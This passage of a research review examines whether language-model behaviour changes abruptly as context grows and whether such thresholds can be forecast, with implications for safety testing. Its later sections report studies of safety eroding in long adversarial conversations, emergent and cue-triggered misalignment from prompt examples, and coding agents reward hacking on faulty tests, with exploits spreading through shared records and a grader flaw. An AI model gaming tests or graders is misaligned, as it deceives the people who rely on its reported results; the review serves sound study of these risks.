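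In linear regression, the number of dimensions plays the role of size. The theory of Lu and colleagues already treats this number as infinite, and noise still smooths out the kink that full regression would otherwise show as context size grows. Adding dimensions therefore wouldn't restore the kink.

### A verdict on each case

No experiment has shown a true discontinuity as context size increases. The persona experiments provide the best evidence for a steep change after a plateau, because their score is continuous and the switch moves as the formula predicts when the starting preference changes. The graph-tracing experiments provide good evidence that performance improves slowly at first and then faster, but not that its slope changes suddenly.

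| Case | How the change with context size looks | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Steep but smooth in some GPT-3.5 tests, gradual or absent in others | Whether the model selects a hypothesis or averages them |
| Graph tracing, predictions | Slow start, then faster improvement | No comparison with an equally flexible smooth curve |
| Graph tracing, representations | Gradual on the map, with an early fall in energy | The fall coincides with the filling of the averaging window |
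| Shuffled weekdays | Calendar predictions drop steeply, then the new order takes over slowly | No measured width |
| Flipped labels | Gradual, and often unfinished | Few example counts in some tests, averages in others |
| Altered arithmetic | Mostly gradual, with one late decline | Averages over nine rules could hide jumps |
| Labels from activations, naming words | Gradual | Combined prompts, and a possible jump before the first measurement |
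| Repeating number series | A real turn in connectivity | Measurements 100 tokens apart, taken over the whole prompt |
| Markov chains | A change in the balance of strategies in two situations | No measured width |
| Linear regression | A kink for full regression without noise, and none for fixed linear attention | How closely ordinary transformers approach full regression |
| Personas | Steep but smooth for strongly resisted personas | Averages over 100 sets of examples could hide jumps |

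A smooth change can still be large. McKenzie notes that some materials, such as glasses, acquire new properties through a smooth crossover, while liquid and gas do not differ qualitatively even though one can change abruptly into the other, because a suitable path of temperatures and pressures connects them without a jump. Similarly, a chat model that gradually goes from rejecting a persona to adopting it has changed as much as one that switches after a single example.

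## Whether the location of a threshold can be predicted

Researchers have tried three ways of predicting the prompt length at which a model's behavior will change steeply. The first is to fit a curve to some tasks or settings and extend it to others. The second is to measure a model's starting preference and how fast it learns on short prompts, then calculate where the switch should come. The third is to derive the location from a theory of how the model works. The persona study used the first method, predicting each switching point from results at nearby steering strengths. The threshold can be derived for linear regression, because full regression without noise needs as many examples as there are dimensions. Predicting the threshold for a new task in an ordinary language model is much harder.

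### A power law for larger graphs

Park and colleagues found that the breakpoint in graph tracing, where accuracy starts to climb quickly, moves to longer contexts on larger graphs according to a power law:

*N\* = c · m^k*

For a square grid, *m* is the number of words along one side. On logarithmic axes, the breakpoints fall along a straight line with slope *k*. Honeycombs show the same trend. Park and colleagues write that the line can be used to predict from the graph's size when the change will come.

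Such a prediction depends heavily on the exponent *k*. The breakpoint on the four-by-four grid is about 26 words. On a 19-by-19 grid, it should be about 577 words if *k* is 2, but about 265 if *k* is 1.5. Park and colleagues fitted their line to graphs they had already measured, and they describe no test in which they predicted a larger graph's breakpoint from those of smaller graphs.

The range of grid sizes is also rather short for identifying a power law. A 19-by-19 grid has 23 times as many words as a four-by-four grid. Over that range, a breakpoint proportional to *n* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of words, would stay within about 7% of a power law. On a grid with 100 times as many words as the 19-by-19 grid, the two formulas would differ by a factor of 1.7.

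Even a perfect power law would reveal little about the cause, because a curve with no breakpoint can produce one. A copier that can predict a word once it has appeared in the context reaches 50% accuracy after about 0.69*n* words, where *n* is the number of distinct words. This context length follows a power law with an exponent of 1 in *n*, or 2 in the side length of the grid. Park and colleagues describe *m* as the number of nodes, although an *m*-by-*m* grid has *m*² nodes, so comparing their exponent with this baseline depends on whether the axis shows the number of nodes or the side length.

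The line also predicts only where the fast climb begins, not the later midpoint that Kowalyshyn and colleagues use as the transition point.

### Whether the links join up at a critical point

Park and colleagues also suggest an explanation that could give the threshold's location without fitting. In bond percolation, a standard model in physics, each possible link between points in a network is added independently with probability *p*. When *p* is low, the links form small, separate clusters. On a very large square grid, one cluster spans the grid once *p* exceeds 1/2. The share of points in this cluster grows continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order.

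The connection to language models comes from the Dirichlet energy. Suppose a model has registered only two links, apple–bird and milk–house. Giving apple and bird the value 1 and milk and house the value −1 makes the energy zero, because linked words have equal values. If the model minimizes energy, PCA will show patterns like this one, with information about which words are in the same cluster but not how they are arranged. A map of the whole grid can appear only after most of the words have joined a single cluster.

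Counting links gives a rough test. A four-by-four grid has 24 links, so half is 12. If every step used a random link, the prompt would contain 12 different links after 16 or 17 steps. A real walk turns straight back on about a third of its steps, so it needs roughly 25 steps, which is almost exactly the measured breakpoint.

The agreement is probably a coincidence. The links used by a single walk are always connected, because each step starts where the last one ended. After 25 steps, a typical walk has visited about 11 of the 16 words, and all 11 belong to one cluster. There are no scattered clusters to join up, so the critical value of 1/2, which assumes independent links, doesn't apply.

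The map of the grid also appears later than it should if it only required a connected graph. After 200 words, a walk has usually used all 24 links at least once, but the map in Llama-3.1-8B's representations is still forming between 200 and 1,400 words.

Independent links describe the ring prompts better, since those prompts list random pairs of neighbors. But a ring is one-dimensional, and two missing links split it. If 90% of the links on a long ring are filled, the chance that any given 20 links in a row are all filled is 12%. An infinitely long ring has no spanning cluster until every link is filled.

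On the 10-word ring, connecting all the words takes nine of the ten links, which requires about 19 random pairs on average. The measured breakpoint is about 13, which is too early even if that number counts pairs rather than words. Larger rings would allow a sharper test, because a 1,000-word ring needs about 340 times as many pairs to connect as a 10-word ring, while a copier needs only 100 times as many to reach the same accuracy. Park and colleagues traced rings of up to 1,000 words, so their curves could provide this test.

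A modified hypothesis could avoid these objections. If the model sometimes fails to register a link it reads, the links it does register can be scattered even though the walk is connected. The threshold would then depend on how often the model registers a link, and researchers would have to measure that rate separately before the theory could predict where the threshold falls.

Park and colleagues consider a hundredfold range of sizes necessary for a test. Their rings already span that range, but rings, unlike grids, have no threshold below full coverage. A suitable test would compare a 1,600-word grid with the 16-word one.

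### A formula for when output turns bad

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derive from the attention mechanism a formula for *n\**, the number of acceptable words a model generates before it switches to undesirable ones. These words become part of the context, so *n\** is a threshold in context size, but it counts the model's own output rather than examples supplied by a user.

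They study a single attention head. Each word has a fixed vector, with *G* for a good word, *B* for a bad one and *P_i* for the words of the prompt. The head weights every word in the context by how well it matches the latest one, adds up the weighted vectors, and outputs the word whose vector best matches the sum. At first the prompt favors *G*. Each *G* that the head outputs then joins the context and shifts the sum. If *B·G* is greater than *G·G*, every new *G* helps *B* more than it helps *G*, and *B* eventually wins:

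*n\* = [Σ e^(P_i·G) P_i·(G − B)] / [e^(G·G) G·(B − G)] − g*

The sum is the prompt's total preference for *G* over *B*, excluding the *g* copies of *G* already in the prompt. The denominator is how much each *G* reduces that preference. This has the same form as the coin-flip threshold, which divides a starting disadvantage by the evidence from each flip.

Johnson and Huo later illustrated the idea with two-dimensional vectors, in which a neutral prompt word is (0.4, −0.3), the good word is (0.8, 0) and the bad word is (0.9, 0.5). Each good output then lowers the preference for *G* by about 0.152. The formula gives the following results, with *n\** rounded up to a whole number:

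| Prompt | Starting preference for the good word | Good words before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral words | 0.303 | 2 |
| The same, plus two words at (0.2, 0.2) | 0.021 | 1 |
| The same, plus two words at (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.508 | 4 |

Words whose vectors point toward the bad word's vector make the switch happen earlier, and words whose vectors point away from it delay the switch. Words whose vectors are perpendicular to it have no effect, so Johnson and Huo conclude that saying "please" to a chatbot makes no difference.

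The derivation is exact for this head, but the head is very simple. It has no information about word order, and it compares words directly, without the learned matrices that a real head applies first. Tipping also requires the good and bad vectors to differ in length, because *B·G* can't exceed *G·G* when their lengths are equal. Real models rescale their vectors before attention, which removes most differences in length, so a switch would have to depend largely on the learned matrices that the formula leaves out. The 2025 paper's only check is a numerical run of the same head, which tipped at the predicted tenth word, confirming the algebra but not testing a language model.

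### Tests of the tipping formula

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), Johnson and Huo have since applied the formula to six real models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They used three questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?". They averaged late-layer activations over six acceptable phrases to get the good vector and over six unacceptable ones to get the bad vector. They let each model generate one token, then predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or after a delay.

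The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. This is weak evidence that the formula beats the simple guess. If the cases were independent, a method that is right 13 times in 18 on average would still get 16 or more right about 9% of the time. The cases are also not independent, because all six models received the same three questions. Sorting cases into "immediate" and "delayed" is also much easier than predicting the number of words.

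Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct cases out of 21. They compared this with a 50% success rate, which is too low a baseline when most cases are immediate. They also ran a complete transformer block with 50 different sets of random weights, and it usually tipped at step 5, while the formula predicts step 4. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the attention matrices were small random variations on the ones the formula assumes.

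The same paper analyzes 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was undesirable strongly predicted whether the next reply would be undesirable (odds ratio 4.7). Conversation length had almost no effect (odds ratio 1.04). These results fit the formula, which depends on content rather than length alone. But any model that tends to continue what is already in its context would show a similar pattern. The analysis also used message labels instead of measured vectors.

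Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the theory to many layers. In the simplest case, the last vector is a mixture of the prompt and the good words generated so far. If the prompt's share of that mixture is *s*, the output tips when

*s = G·(B − G) / [(P − G)·(G − B)]*

With the two-dimensional vectors above, this happens when the prompt's share falls to 42%. The number of layers affects how quickly the share falls. In this version, Huo and Johnson still assume one head per layer, direct comparison between words and no information about word order. They again report success in 19 of 21 cases, but acknowledge that one outcome is more common than the other and that the cases depend on one another.

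### Measuring the start of the curve

A forecaster could also avoid deriving anything from the model's internals and use its behavior on short prompts. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), comes close to a direct test. They trained small models on text from five artificial sources and measured how the probability of the correct next symbol rose with the number of examples. Their formula for this probability is

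*p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))*

Here *P₁* is the probability of each example under the correct source, and *P₂* is its probability under the others. The starting probabilities of the correct source and the others are *ρ₁* and *ρ₂*, and *K* sets how much each example counts. The values *P₁* = 1, *P₂* = 1/2 and *K* = 1 describe the listener who chooses between a strict pattern and a fair coin.

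Arora and colleagues compared this formula with three others. They first fitted each one to whole curves, then fitted it again to only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. The typical errors, as a share of the average probability, were:

| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
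| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |

The four formulas fit the whole curve almost equally well, but in forecasting, the worst has more than twice the error of the best. A close fit to a complete curve is therefore a poor guide to how well a formula will forecast.

This is still easier than predicting a late switch. The five sources were equally common in training, so each started with a probability of about 20% (log-odds of only −1.4), and the probability of the correct source can start rising visibly with the first few examples. With a strongly resisted persona, a forecaster would see almost no change over many examples.

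Arora and colleagues also studied models in which further training had suppressed some of the sources, a case closer to the persona problem. Their main comparison for these models covers fits to whole curves. They found that small amounts of this training changed a model's starting preferences much more than its knowledge of each source. Similarly, they report that alignment training made harmful behavior in Llama 3.1 8B less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples.

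If this holds generally, a developer could measure the learning rate before alignment training and only the starting preference afterward. Suppose a base model has starting log-odds of −2 for some behavior, with an evidence strength γ of 0.5 and a discount exponent α of 0.5, so it will switch at 16 examples. If alignment training lowers the starting log-odds to −6 and changes nothing else, the switch should move to 144 examples. The developer could calculate this without running any long prompts on the aligned model.

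Kowalyshyn and colleagues offer a rule for the starting preference, which falls as a graph needs more bits to describe. They checked their curves on held-out walks, but those came from the same ring and grid, so the rule still needs a test on a third graph. A good choice would be a four-by-four grid with its opposite edges joined, which has 32 links, compared with 24 for the ordinary grid and 16 for the ring. The rule predicts that the joined grid's starting log-odds will be exactly as far below the ordinary grid's as those are below the ring's. To predict the transition point as well, they would need a similar rule for how strongly each step counts as evidence, which they currently fit separately for each graph.

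### A decisive test

The missing experiment would estimate a model's starting preference and learning rate from a few examples, predict *N\** for a task and model not used to develop the method, and only then run the longer prompts. Two papers from October 2026 provide useful parts of it.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses a task in which the evidence from each example can be calculated exactly. The correct answer appears 95% of the time, and 16 wrong answers share the remaining 5%. An example adds about 5.4 on average to the log-odds of the true rule if two candidate rules disagree about it, and nothing if they agree. In simulations with up to 64 examples, the evidence grew linearly, as calculated. All the rules start out equally likely, so this task has no long plateau, though making the true rule rare in training could create one.

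*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) shows how to separate the two quantities in ordinary language models. It records a model's belief in a hypothesis before any evidence, then reveals findings one at a time and measures how far the log-odds move. A large movement isn't necessarily justified, since the model that moved most also had the least accurate probabilities. Forecasting a switch, though, depends on how far the model moves, whether or not the movement is justified.

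The early measurements would have to be very precise. The following table uses starting log-odds of −6.9 and an evidence strength of 0.69, as in the earlier coin-flip example, and changes only the discount exponent:

| Examples | Log-odds if α = 0.5 | Log-odds if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.90 | −6.90 |
| 2 | −5.92 | −5.99 |
| 8 | −4.95 | −5.31 |
| 32 | −3.00 | −4.14 |
| Transition point | 100 examples | 316 examples |

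After eight examples, the new behavior has a probability of 0.7% in one case and 0.5% in the other. Telling these apart by counting answers would take thousands of answers, so the test requires access to the model's probabilities. Estimating α from other tasks on the same model would also help, if α is similar across tasks.

The researchers should publish their predictions before running the long prompts, and choose tasks whose predicted switches range from perhaps 20 to 500 examples. They should report how many times too high or too low each prediction was, not just a correlation. The method should beat simple alternatives, such as guessing the typical transition point of the other tasks. Some tasks should have a predicted switch beyond the longest prompt, so that false alarms also count against the method.

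Extrapolating from how fast a model learns early in the prompt would fail to predict some thresholds, however precise the measurements were. If a series repeats every 64 numbers, a forecaster who measured the rate of learning over the first 50 would get zero and predict that the model never learns the pattern. Predicting this threshold requires knowing the structure of the prompt in advance.

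## What thresholds mean for forecasting and testing model behavior

A developer who can't predict a threshold has to find it by testing, but most safety tests are too short to find one. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that most safety tests use a single harmful prompt, and that those using whole conversations commonly stop after three to ten turns. A model could pass all of these tests and still behave differently after 200 messages.

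### How far a small change moves the threshold

The belief formula fitted to the personas is *N\** = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)), where *b* is the model's initial resistance. The exponent magnifies any change in *b*. Halving *b* halves *N\** if α is 0, but cuts it to a quarter if α is 0.5 and to a sixteenth if α is 0.75. Doubling γ, for instance by choosing more convincing examples, has the same effect as halving *b*.

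Suppose a model has *b* = −8, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5 for some unwanted behavior, so that it switches at 256 examples. With 100 examples in the prompt, the behavior appears in about 5% of answers. If an update then halves the model's resistance, so that *b* = −4, the switch moves to 64 examples and the same 100 examples produce the behavior in 73% of answers.

The update would be hard to detect in a test without examples. The behavior's share of answers would rise from 0.03% to 1.8%, so a tester who asked 50 questions would still have a 40% chance of never seeing it.

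### What log-odds show before the behavior appears

The original model, with *b* = −8, also illustrates why flat results on short prompts are weak evidence of safety:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the behavior | Chance of not seeing it in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 16 | −6 | 0.2% | 78% |
| 64 | −4 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 144 | −2 | 12% | almost none |
| 256 | 0 | 50% | almost none |

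After 16 examples, the log-odds have moved a quarter of the way to the switch, but a tester who counts answers will probably not see the new behavior. In the persona study, Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output. This method can detect a behavior that would occur only once in 3,000 answers, and repeating it at several short context lengths would show whether the log-odds are rising.

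This method works best when the answer is a single word known in advance. When an agent writes a program or a model reasons at length before answering, there is no such pair of probabilities to compare. The tester also has to know which behavior to look for. The method can also raise false alarms, because a rise at short context lengths can level off before the behavior becomes common, as it did for some flipped labels.

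### Long conversations with chatbots

Microsoft ran into trouble with long conversations in early 2023, within a week of adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into unsuitable answers, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. It then limited sessions to five turns, after which users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. It soon raised the limit to six turns and intended to raise it further. Five turns was a practical limit rather than a measured threshold, since the company's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns.

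In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI similarly acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its safeguards. OpenAI described a trend but did not say at what conversation length the decline begins.

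Two later OpenAI updates reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations that the company had assembled, in which failure was especially likely. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The percentage improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements.

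The 2026 update also shows that more context should sometimes change a model's behavior. A request that looks harmless alone can be alarming after earlier signs of distress, so the model has to become more cautious as those signs accumulate. If it crosses the threshold for caution too late, it can cause harm. ChatGPT can now carry short notes about serious risks from one conversation into another, so a test of a single conversation may leave out context that affects the answer.

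Salmani and Lewis tracked how the share of safe replies changed over long conversations with three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who persistently pursued a harmful goal, related to either specialized medical advice or weapons. A separate classifier rated every reply as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and goal, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies.

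The safe share fell by 39 to 57 points over the first six replies, but by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. These averages show no sign of a late threshold, but they would hide abrupt switches that occurred at different points in individual conversations. Salmani and Lewis recommend recording when the first unsafe reply occurs, which would help show whether this happens.

Length alone may not cause the decline, because repeated requests and earlier unsafe replies also accumulate. Harsher pressure from the simulated user is an unlikely explanation, because the classifier generally rated that user's messages as safer over time while the model's replies kept getting worse. However, the classifier might miss a mild follow-up question that serves a harmful goal.

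### When more examples do less

Emergent misalignment means that a model picks up a narrow bad habit and then gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found it after additional training, but examples in a prompt can also produce it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, filled prompts with either reckless financial advice or false beliefs, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, most of them about other things. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

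| Examples in the prompt | Reckless financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Financial advice had its largest effect at the smallest number of examples tested, so any upward threshold lies at one or two examples. The effect then weakened as the model refused more often. A developer who tested only with 64 examples would have greatly underestimated the risk. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for each column, so the decline could come from the particular examples they added.

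How the prompt presented the examples mattered more than their number. In a larger experiment with ten sets of eight examples, misaligned answers were about 30 percentage points more common when the prompt presented the harmful answers as worked examples, each following its question, than when it presented the same text as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. When the harmful answers appeared as the assistant's earlier replies in a conversation, the rate stayed below 5% unless the user also asked the model to continue the pattern.

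Instructions had a similarly large effect. When the user's message told Gemini to continue the pattern of the financial advice, 53% of its answers were misaligned. Adding a system message (a higher-priority instruction from the developer) that described the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to 0 of 105 answers. Even if the true rate was as high as 3.5%, the system message lowered the log-odds of a misaligned answer by about 3.4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect in a smaller test, although 0 misaligned answers out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%.

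A particular cue in the prompt can also trigger a change in behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on narrow bad behavior and then treated with common countermeasures. These models could appear well behaved in standard tests, but misbehaved broadly when the prompt contained cues from the original training. A longer prompt would reveal this problem only if the added text happened to include such a cue.

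### A threshold at one example

AI agents often read one another's work, so one bad example can enter many prompts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.

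Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Among these realistic settings, gpt-4.1 shows the clearest threshold, at a single example. The first cheat raised its log-odds by about 4.1, while the next two together added 0.9. For gpt-5.6-terra, the increases were 1.9 and 0.4. Fitting the belief formula to either model gives a discount exponent α of about 0.81. The agreement between the models could easily be luck, since three points determine the curve exactly and the samples are small.

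The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The difference is about 2.5 in log-odds, which would move the switch in the earlier example from 256 examples to 121.

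An accepted cheat gives an agent evidence about which behavior is normal and also shows it code that works. Seeing such code may be why 59 of 172 agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The belief formula doesn't distinguish between making an agent more willing to cheat and showing it how.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem three rounds after one cheat was planted, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

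Clearing the context reduced repeat cheating. Among agents that continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a similar spread in a Google DeepMind simulation with 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The simulation shows how fast an exploit can spread between agents, but it doesn't measure how many examples an agent needs to see before copying it.

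### Whether thresholds are too specific to forecast

Bigelow and colleagues think that predicting transition points may become essential for using language models safely. Johnson and Huo propose a monitor that would recalculate their tipping formula during a conversation and warn when harmful output is near. It is intended for models that run on phones without an internet connection, where no outside filter can intervene. The monitor would also flag uncertain cases, in which the good and bad outputs are almost equally favored. The formula is weak on negation. In both of its misses, the output looked undesirable word by word but was acceptable as a whole sentence, as in "The Earth is not flat".

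The opposing view is that thresholds depend on too many details to forecast. Llama-3.1-8B needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. Cheating agents needed only one example, and reckless financial advice lost its effect as examples accumulated. A forecast based on the number of examples alone would also miss the effect of presenting the same text as a document instead of a worked example.

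The evidence supports forecasting thresholds mainly when the model, the behavior and the prompt format stay the same. Persona thresholds at one steering strength can be predicted from those at nearby strengths, but nobody has shown that a threshold for a new task can be predicted. Developers should therefore use forecasts to choose which context lengths to test, and still run the tests.

Doubling the number of examples from one test to the next covers the range from 0 to 1,024 with only twelve prompt lengths (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on). The tests should include the small numbers because Vaid's threshold lies between zero and one example. The prompts should also contain what the model will encounter in use, including its own earlier mistakes and, as Vaid recommends, the graded work of other agents. One sentence can shift the log-odds by two or three, so developers should repeat these tests whenever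 they change the instructions or the weights.

A developer who can't test long contexts can reasonably limit their length instead, as Microsoft did with Bing. But a limit protects only against thresholds above it. A five-turn session could still include a single accepted cheat, which was enough to change most agents' behavior.
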